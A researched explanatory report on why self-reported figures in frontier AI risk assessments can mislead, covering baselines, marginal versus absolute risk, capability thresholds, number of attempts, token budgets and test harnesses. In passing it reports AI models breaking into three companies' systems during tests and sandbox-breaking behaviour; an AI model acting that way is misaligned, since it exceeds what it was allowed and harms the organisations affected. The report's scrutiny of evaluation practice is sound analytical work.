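# Reliability of self-reported baseline data in AI risk assessments

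## Which figures go into an AI risk assessment, and who supplies them?

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgment of how likely an AI model is to contribute to serious harm and how bad that harm could be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has separate risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. The companies that build the most capable models normally write the assessments themselves.

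Companies publish the results in two kinds of document. A system card comes out with a new model and contains its test results and safety findings. A risk report is a periodic written argument about the level of risk from a company's models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issues a system card with every release and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Both documents contain verdicts such as "low risk". Each verdict is based on inputs, meaning every figure, comparison or judgment that the company used in the assessment. A reader who accepts the inputs has usually accepted most of the verdict already, so the question of reliability is about the inputs.

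In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list the usual stages of risk management in any industry as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. They point out that the criteria for acceptable risk are already set in the planning stage. AI companies follow roughly this order.

### One assessment, from threat to verdict

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted customers. The public gets the same model with stricter safeguards, under the name Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic had to judge, among other things, whether Mythos could help someone develop a new biological weapon.

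An AI risk assessment starts with a description of the threat. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, describes moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert backing, who make or obtain a novel chemical or biological weapon capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic wrote this scenario and judged its likelihood itself, while conceding that the threat model was "inherently uncertain". Outsiders can read and dispute the scenario but cannot see everything that supports it; the table of contents lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]". The choice of scenario matters because measuring help for an expert team requires a different test from measuring help for a beginner.

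The next figure is the baseline against which the company compares the model. The natural one here is what the same people could have done without Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the relevant passage of the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent figure for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September, was 8.4 days. The passage therefore has two baselines, people without the model and an earlier model. The first is an estimate by graders rather than a measured time, and readers have no means of redoing it.

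The kind of risk a company reports also depends on whether it uses a baseline. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds over a stated baseline, and absolute risk is the total, with no baseline subtracted. Anthropic has committed to discussing both in its risk reports, using other developers' systems as the baseline for marginal risk.

People then test the model. In the Mythos exercise, participants worked on one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no report had so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. When a company runs the test, it picks the tasks and the scoring rules. Less visibly, it also controls how much effort goes into getting the model's best performance (elicitation)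 and the software and tools around the model (the harness).

How much of this outsiders see varies widely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of sharing with outside evaluators. At the minimal level, the company only makes assertions about its internal test runs. At the substantial level, it also shares the method, sample size and confidence intervals. At the comprehensive level, it adds full internal reports and transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave. System cards usually give readers an amount of information between the first two levels.

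The company then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous Mythos model describes the relevant threshold, CB-2, as functionally replacing the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. That description contains no number. thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he asked what higher score would have changed the answer, and the passages he quoted from the card don't give one. OpenAI's top threshold for cyberattacks also depends on judgment. It includes the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and someone has to decide how many systems count as "many".

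The company sets the threshold as well as supplying the score. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. In the same month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document that contains its own thresholds, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, since old tests can become too easy for newer models, but the public learns of the revision from the company that the threshold is meant to bind.

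The verdict comes last. For novel weapons, it was that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The same release shows how much a verdict can depend on which inputs the company counts. A separate Anthropic threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the system card of 9 November, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 had not met it. In a stock-market filing on 10 November, the company declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) argued in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. That seems right, but someone who read only the system card would not have learned that the company had also declared the threshold met.

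A few outsiders see more than the public does. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, all tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also gave METR a non-public supplement when METR reviewed part of the February risk report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The raw records mostly stay inside the company. After Anthropic's models broke into three companies' systems during tests, members of Congress complained in a letter that Anthropic had not yet released the relevant logs (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

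### Four ways an input can mislead

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, has promised stronger safeguards once its model solves half the tasks in a laboratory-planning test. Its published score on the test could be misleading in any of four ways.

- **Honest error.** The model solves 62 of 200 tasks and Larkfield reports 31%. Nobody has noticed that 80 of the tasks crashed before the model could start. On the 120 that ran, the rate was 52%.
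- **Tuning.** The model gets ten tries at each task. Averaged over all tries, it succeeds 38% of the time; if one success in ten is enough, it solves 64% of the tasks. Researchers use both methods. Larkfield's staff look at both results, publish the 38% and describe the method accurately.
- **Omission.** Larkfield runs the test once with the model alone, which scores 38%, and once with a biologist guiding it, which scores 57%. The system card contains no trace of the second test.
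- **Falsification.** The rate is 57%, the team knows that it is 57%, and the team prints 37%.

In all four cases the reader sees a figure safely below the threshold.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that, for eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on its contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the gap from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had listed such filters among its protections in its February report, during the gap. If nobody at the company knew about the gap in February, that input was an honest error. Outsiders have little evidence besides the company's account, though Anthropic volunteered that account, which makes it somewhat more credible.

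It is also difficult to prove that a company has left nothing out. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs when it investigated the break-ins, but readers can't judge how reassuring that number is without knowing which runs it includes and how many there were in total. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked which period, models and types of test the runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

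Tuning is the hardest of the four to prove. Repeating the calculation exposes an honest error, an omitted test leaves logs and colleagues who remember it, and a false figure contradicts a record somewhere. A tuned figure agrees with every record, and the method behind it would survive peer review. It is tuning only because of why the company chose that method, and proving this means showing that the company would have chosen differently if the results had come out the other way. A scrupulous team that settled on averages before seeing any data would publish the same 38% with the same description. To tell the two teams apart, an investigator needs dated plans, discarded analyses or candid staff, all of which are inside the company.

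Ziosi and colleagues describe a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, which makes this worse. A company can choose among many defensible methods without doing anything that a critic could call wrong, whereas a departure from an agreed method would stand out and need an excuse.

Whether a model crosses the AI research threshold can depend on which rule the company uses. thezvi cited a central estimate of 1.88 for the acceleration, against a threshold of 2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 refits, the figure was 2 or more. A company that goes by the central estimate can report that the model is below the threshold, but one that needs to rule out a doubling can't. Both rules are reasonable, and there is no evidence here that Anthropic chose between them to get a particular result.

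### Wanting to look safe and capable at once

A company that sells a model has reasons to push the same score in opposite directions. It wants to look safe to regulators, because crossing a threshold brings extra safeguards, which take money and time, and sometimes a halt. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI concluded it could not rule out the top cyber level for Astra, a model it had not yet released, it paused a significant number of research workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard.

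Anthropic wants to look capable to customers. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that the model solved two open problems in black-hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic also promoted the model's bug-finding. According to company figures cited by Help Net Security, it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. The same ability can help defenders repair flaws and attackers exploit them. The company's shares began trading ten days after the launch. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that day not to yield to commercial pressure.

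The two pressures do not cancel out, because they can affect different figures. A company can present a model's best results on the sales page and emphasize its weaknesses in the risk assessment, and both accounts can be accurate. In the biology exercise, Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 highly capable at reviewing literature, which is good for sales, and poor at judging which ideas were new, which supports a low risk rating.

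Companies sometimes report findings that seem to go against their interests. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and OpenAI lost working time because of its own finding on Astra. But a danger rating also advertises a powerful product, so outsiders cannot tell from the rating alone whether it is candid or self-serving. thezvi called it plausible that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 at AI research to keep it under the threshold, because METR had tested an earlier version that was stronger at it. That is weak evidence for a serious charge, since developers change models before release for many reasons.

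### Why companies assess themselves, and why that is not enough

The best argument for self-assessment is that the company knows the model. Its staff trained it, can test versions without safeguards and can watch it in daily use. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, cites this access as an advantage and adds that internal methods were then more mature than external ones. An outside team would also struggle to keep up if it started afresh for each system card, since Anthropic published at least four between 24 July and 9 November 2026.

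Some information is kept confidential for safety reasons. A full transcript of a weapons test may itself be hazardous, and Anthropic has withheld the names of organisations in its incident reports to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Developers' promises to publish allow for such omissions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to share results publicly while minimising information hazards and protecting "commercially sensitive information". Withholding commercial information is much harder to defend on safety grounds, and an outsider cannot tell which of the two reasons lies behind a given deletion.

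Another argument against compulsory publication is that it would discourage candour. BSA, a software trade association, told the NTIA that it would make internal assessments less thorough, so fewer problems would come to light. BSA's members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the mechanism is believable, since people write more freely when they don't expect a hostile reader.

None of this removes the conflict of interest. The NTIA concluded that self-assessments were unlikely to be sufficient, because companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would, and because other fields had found independent evaluation necessary. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details should stay secret, and infer that publication alone can never give readers good grounds for trust, so someone independent has to see the secret material.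 They write that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Even when outsiders get access, developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors publish.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, describe the resulting position as "trust but verify", which means drawing on the industry's expertise while having someone else check its safety claims and risk assessments. Few people on either side reject that in principle, but the check can remain optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's risk report, but thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

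## How much does the choice of baseline change the result?

Marginal risk is the result of a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk at the baseline

Marginal risk is absolute risk minus baseline risk, so a company that picks a different baseline gets a different marginal risk, even if the model, its safeguards and its users are the same.

The simplest baseline is a world without modern AI, where a would-be attacker has textbooks and a search engine. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) applies this baseline to real cases of misuse to try to measure how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it. A company can also use the AI available at a fixed date as the baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023 in its threshold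 for novel weapons. A company can also compare a model with one of its own earlier models. According to thezvi, Anthropic did this in August 2026 when it described an internal system, Model 2, as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". A competitor's model can also serve as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), adds human performance on the same task as another option.

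### Five small steps

As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% without modern AI. Five models then come out one after another, and each raises the risk by a fifth of its previous level.

| | Yearly risk | Added over the level before (points) | Added over the world without AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1.00% | – | – |
| Model A | 1.20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
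| Model B | 1.44% | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Model C | 1.73% | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Model D | 2.07% | 0.35 | 1.07 |
| Model E | 2.49% | 0.41 | 1.49 |

If each developer compared its model with the previous one, a rule against adding more than half a percentage point to the yearly risk of an attack would allow all five models. By the time model E was released, the yearly risk would have reached about 2.5%, and the chance of at least one attack in ten years would have risen from just under 10% to about 22%. If the developers instead compared their models with a world without AI, the same rule would stop model C.

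Suppose that one company made C and E, a rival made D, and A was the best model of 2023. The company can truthfully report the marginal risk of E as 1.49 percentage points above a world without AI, 1.29 above the models of 2023, 0.76 above its own previous model, or 0.41 above its rival's. The highest figure is more than three and a half times the lowest, although the absolute risk is 2.49% in every case. Publishing the 0.41 because it is the lowest would be tuning, but the company could defend that choice to any reviewer.

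Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call the two ends of this range pre-AI and post-AI baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only 2023 technology, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called a similar problem "risk creep". Alaga and Chen want developers to state which baseline they use, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

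A post-AI baseline is still the right one for some decisions. It shows that releasing E would increase risk by 0.41 percentage points, whereas a pre-AI baseline would also attribute to E the risk that A to D had already created. But someone also has to judge whether a risk of 2.49% is tolerable, and the 0.41-point increase can't settle that. A pre-AI baseline also becomes harder to observe every year, since attackers and defenders now both use AI.

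Comparing a new model with an earlier one can understate the improvement when the tests become too easy. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If both models score close to the maximum, the difference between their scores is close to zero, however much better the new model is.

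Some thresholds are defined relative to a baseline. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so the company has to specify the starting pace. The February 2026 version of its policy referred to progress between 2018 and 2024, according to the version history from Anthropic (2026). Since July, the new pace has to be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has observed without such help.

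The choice of baseline can determine whether the threshold is crossed. If progress without AI tools would by now have slowed to half its old pace, and the tools bring it back to that pace, then progress is twice as fast as it would be today without them but no faster than it was in the past. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that such a case does not cross the threshold, because the slowdown might keep cancelling out the speed-up and so prevent runaway acceleration. That argument is reasonable, but it means that the company could correctly report being below the threshold while AI is responsible for half of all progress.

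### Where the baseline figure comes from

Someone has to estimate the yearly risk of a catastrophe in a world without AI, because nobody can look it up. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, and they have applied the method mainly to cyberattacks.

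The team begins with a specific scenario, defined by a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. It then breaks the scenario's risk into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. For the baseline, the team estimates each quantity assuming that attackers make little or no use of AI. It starts from historical frequencies (base rates) and adds incident reports and case histories. An expert in the field then reviews the whole scenario. In one trial, the team deliberately included falsified estimates to see whether the reviewer would object.

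They bring in AI only after this. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. Each answer is a best guess and a plausible range. A computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges and combines them to produce a spread of possible totals. The marginal risk is the difference between the totals with and without AI.

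Suppose twenty criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $3 million. The baseline is then $6 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 4%, losses rise to $12 million, so the marginal risk is $6 million. If the analyst had instead estimated a 3% success rate without AI, the baseline would be $9 million and the marginal risk only $3 million. Raising the baseline estimate by one percentage point halves the model's apparent effect. Anyone who wants a low marginal figure therefore has an interest in a high baseline, and a high baseline looks cautious because it takes a pessimistic view of the world before AI.

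Cybercrime leaves records, but data on harm that AI has demonstrably caused are scarce, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. They mention biological weapons as an exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk, but that limit is loose. If the true risk were 1% a year, the chance of 30 years without an attack would be about 74%. At 5% a year, it would still be about 21%. A company could defend either figure as its baseline. If it believed that the risk with its model was 6% a year, the marginal risk would be five percentage points with the lower baseline and one with the higher.

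Expert judgment still leaves the baseline very uncertain. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the chance that a given threat actor would try to make a novel weapon at 1% to 10%, and the chance of success at 1% to 10%. It put the chance that someone would then use the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. The overall estimates ranged 400-fold, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. thezvi thought even 1 in 50 was too low for a world without AI. He also asked whether the chance of success depends on how much the AI helps. If it does, an estimate can't serve as a baseline without stating how much help it assumes.

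As Murray and colleagues note, loss of control over AI systems has no ordinary baseline, because without AI there is no AI to lose control of. The marginal risk over a pre-AI baseline therefore equals the absolute risk, and only counting other AI systems in the baseline makes the marginal figure smaller.

### The companies' case

A marginal figure is usually easier to produce than an absolute one. Williams and colleagues accept this, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and there is little evidence for calculating their probability. A comparison can be informative even when both probabilities are doubtful, since an error that affects both equally cancels out of their ratio. *MARIA* (2025), a proposal for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system, recommends estimating the difference between the two instead of the absolute risk,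 because the true outcomes are often unavailable for both. Its baseline is the process being replaced, so it supports the use of marginal risk in general but gives little support for comparison with a competitor.

The argument for using a competitor as the baseline is that a developer's safeguards achieve less if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker protection, because an attacker can use that model instead. Anthropic's 2025 policy described the extra risk from relaxing its own safeguards in this situation as "small". OpenAI's April 2025 framework made the related point that a rival's lax safeguards would "limit the degree" to which OpenAI could reduce risk.

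Anthropic argued in its 2026 policy that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Another reason, which Williams and colleagues did not find stated in any framework, is that safeguards take time and money, and a company that has them competes with companies that don't. But they point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

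If anyone can download a dangerous model for free, a strict filter on an identical model does little to stop a determined attacker. But it is difficult to show that a real case fits this description.

### Three steps, and where each can fail

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to risk relative to competitors. Some of the references are vague. Amazon's framework, for example, concerns help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include other AI models. Microsoft's does include them, since it counts help beyond that of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

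The practice is unusual outside AI. European transport regulation has a principle that new systems must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, but that sets a minimum level of safety. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its precautions because a competitor had killed more passengers. The closest parallel they find is in virus research, where another laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but regulators supervise those laboratories strictly.

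Before it relaxes a safeguard on these grounds, a company has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold. The dangerous mistake is to overestimate the rival. Developers find it hard to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards while still unsure whether the model needed them. A company knows a rival's model mainly through system cards, papers and press releases, and the tests behind them may not be comparable with its own. Companies also like to look capable to customers, so one company's marketing boast can end up in another's risk assessment. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI has published one such exercise with Anthropic.

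The company must also show that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and it can underestimate them. Developers keep some protections secret for security or commercial reasons, and watching how a model behaves won't reveal everything they did before release. Two companies can also achieve the same protection with quite different techniques. Developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to measure a rival's any better.

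The developer then has to conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk, so it must first decide how large an increase would be meaningful. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues argue that this conclusion holds only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For example, a terrorist may not know which model is the most dangerous and may just use the most famous one. The terrorist would then benefit if that model's developer had relaxed its safeguards because a little-known rival was riskier.

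The reasoning is weaker still for harm that nobody intends. If a second popular model starts giving bad health advice or encouraging suicide, more people are exposed, because the two models have different users. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of causing a loss of control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%, and if both escaped, each might worsen the harm from the other.

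Even with perfect information, a single defector can lower the standard for the whole industry if every company measures itself against the least careful one. The standard can also fall gradually, as with models A to E, through decisions that each look harmless.

The blog post *Marginal Risk is BS* makes the objection more bluntly. It uses the analogy of a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and which then learns about the risks other laboratories are taking. The discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong includes a rough estimate that one developer's marginal risk should be between a third and a tenth of the total, since there are only three to ten frontier developers. A reply disputes this with a case of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. In that case, the probability that at least one of them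 causes a disaster is 99.2%, and removing one developer only lowers it to 96%. Each developer can therefore claim a marginal risk of 3.2 points, and the three claims add up to 9.6 of the 99.2 points, so most of the risk is not counted in any developer's figure. Each developer's marginal risk also falls as the other two become more likely to cause a disaster.

### What the clauses permit

Anthropic has since replaced the clause that Williams and colleagues examined. The May 2025 policy let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, instead has one column for the protections that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do, and another for more ambitious industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own.

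In one respect this is a bigger concession than the old clause. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of its rivals, except in unusual circumstances. The new policy drops that commitment from the start, though it does include promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic clearly leads with a model that crosses the automated research threshold, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, which is the same difficulty Williams and colleagues found in the older clauses.

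The policy defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic relies partly on this argument when industry-wide absolute risk is high, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. These are substantial requirements, but Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether the argument played a major role.

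As of October 2025, OpenAI's clause had stricter conditions than Anthropic's old one. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released a system with high or critical capability without comparable safeguards. It could then adjust its own safeguards only if it judged that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, acknowledged the change publicly, and stayed more protective than the rival. OpenAI could meet the last condition with very few safeguards if the rival had almost none. The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 may change the clause.

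In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of certain protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but the September version still allowed weaker security for a model if its capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

Meta's February 2025 framework built the comparison into its threshold. A model counted as critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, if two models could each enable the same attack, neither is critical, because the attack could go ahead with the other. Williams and colleagues said it was unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice. They also describe a similar legal case, in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines and any two exposures are enough to cause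 the disease. Every mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold each of them liable.

### Both figures in one report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers both absolute and marginal risk, which thezvi welcomed. The company's policy commits it to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the February rewrite, describes assessing both kinds of risk as a way for the company to signal concern about the whole industry. If Anthropic published only the marginal figure, a reader could not tell a safe model from a dangerous one whose competitors are also dangerous.

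Anthropic rated the absolute risk low for each of the three threats it analysed, though it was less confident than before in the rating for automated research and noted that biological risk was not negligible. While the absolute ratings are low, the marginal argument matters little. It would matter much more if one of them rose and Anthropic wanted to carry on.

In the report, Anthropic also argued that its presence at the frontier is beneficial, citing its safeguards, its openness about risks and its support for some safety legislation. It concluded that its continued development passes a cost-benefit test. thezvi saw some merit in the claims but observed that the company could not be objective about them.

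By thezvi's account, Anthropic also acknowledged in the report that its work speeds up AI development elsewhere, which makes the competitor baseline harder to use. Other developers train models on Claude's outputs without permission and use Claude in their own research, Anthropic's ideas spread, and its success attracts investment to the field. Some of the capability in rival models therefore comes from Anthropic. When the company subtracts the risk from those models to find its own marginal risk, it subtracts part of its own contribution, which the policy's word "unavoidably" describes poorly.

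## How far can test settings and comparison groups change a score?

Even if everyone accepts the baseline, the model's score still depends on how the company runs the test. A score of 31% means that the model solved 31% of the tasks with a particular set of tools, amount of computing power, number of tries and method of marking. Weak choices usually lower the score. A company that wants to show that its model is below a capability threshold can therefore get a reassuring score by putting little effort into elicitation, and still describe the test truthfully.

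### Number of attempts

If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. A model that succeeds on 15% of attempts has about a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, 48% in four, and 73% in eight. If a company's threshold is 50%, the model scores well below it with one attempt but well above it with eight.

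The right number of attempts depends on the threat. A criminal looking for a way into a network can often tell at once whether an attack has worked, and can run the model again if it hasn't, so the chance of at least one success matters most. If one failure alerts the defenders, the success rate on a single attempt is more relevant. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends also reporting the expected cost of each success. If each attempt cost $200, for example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time would cost an average of $4,000 per success, which many criminals could afford.

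The formula overstates the gain when some tasks are beyond the model. At Larkfield, the hypothetical company from earlier, the model averaged a 38% success rate over ten tries at each task. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 99% of them at least once. It solved only 64%, and failed all ten tries on the other 36%. Readers can't convert between the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once, so the company has to publish both.

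Too few attempts can also hide an ability completely. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the model's true success rate was 30%, a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of failing, and five attempts would have had a 17% chance of all failing.

### Computing budget

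A model working on a long task uses tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes, to take notes, run programs and check the results. Testers normally cap the number of tokens and record a failure if the model reaches the cap before it finishes. In one AISI test of simulated network attacks, which OpenAI cites in its playbook, raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest cap.

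AISI has since measured the effect in several fields. *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the number of tokens from 1 million to 10 million raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Time horizons increased much more. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For an 80% success rate on cyber tasks, AISI estimated the horizon of the best current models at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

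The change is so large because a low cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. They use millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a cap below 30 million tokens. A company that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no successes on it, however many attempts it made. These long tasks are also the most relevant to serious harm.

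A low token cap can also distort the comparison with an earlier model, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. In AISI's example, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the cap went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Its horizon was less than an hour and a half below the estimates for the best current models at the low cap, and about ten hours below them at the high cap. With the low cap, a company could truthfully report a much smaller improvement over its previous model.

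Large token budgets are expensive, so companies have a fair reason to cap them. Even AISI, for three of the models in its April 2026 tests, averaged 15 runs each at up to 10 million tokens but only 5 at up to 100 million. Extra tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. A tester can see whether they are still helping by plotting the score against the budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is a lower bound on what the model can do, and both AISI and OpenAI want testers to report it that way.

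### Harness

The harness controls, among other things, what a model can remember during a task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, published by the ARC Prize Foundation. In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. The table gives some of the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, grouped by how much reasoning the testers allowed.

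| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores with the two harnesses were 62.7% and 99.9%. At low effort, the better harness raised the score more than fivefold. It was also cheaper at every setting, so saving money can't explain the other harness's lower scores.

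OpenAI had noticed the problem two months earlier, when its previous model did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

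ARC Prize uses a plain harness to test every company's model under the same conditions, so that a difference in scores reflects a difference between the models. A comparison that mixes harnesses loses this advantage. OpenAI used the 99.9% in its launch announcement for Astra, and many news outlets set that figure beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison without saying so.

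Risk assessments need different tests from league tables, because attackers can use whatever harness works best. OpenAI accepts this in its playbook, which calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". It asks outside testers to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding software. This suits OpenAI commercially because its models look better in Codex, but they also look more dangerous there.

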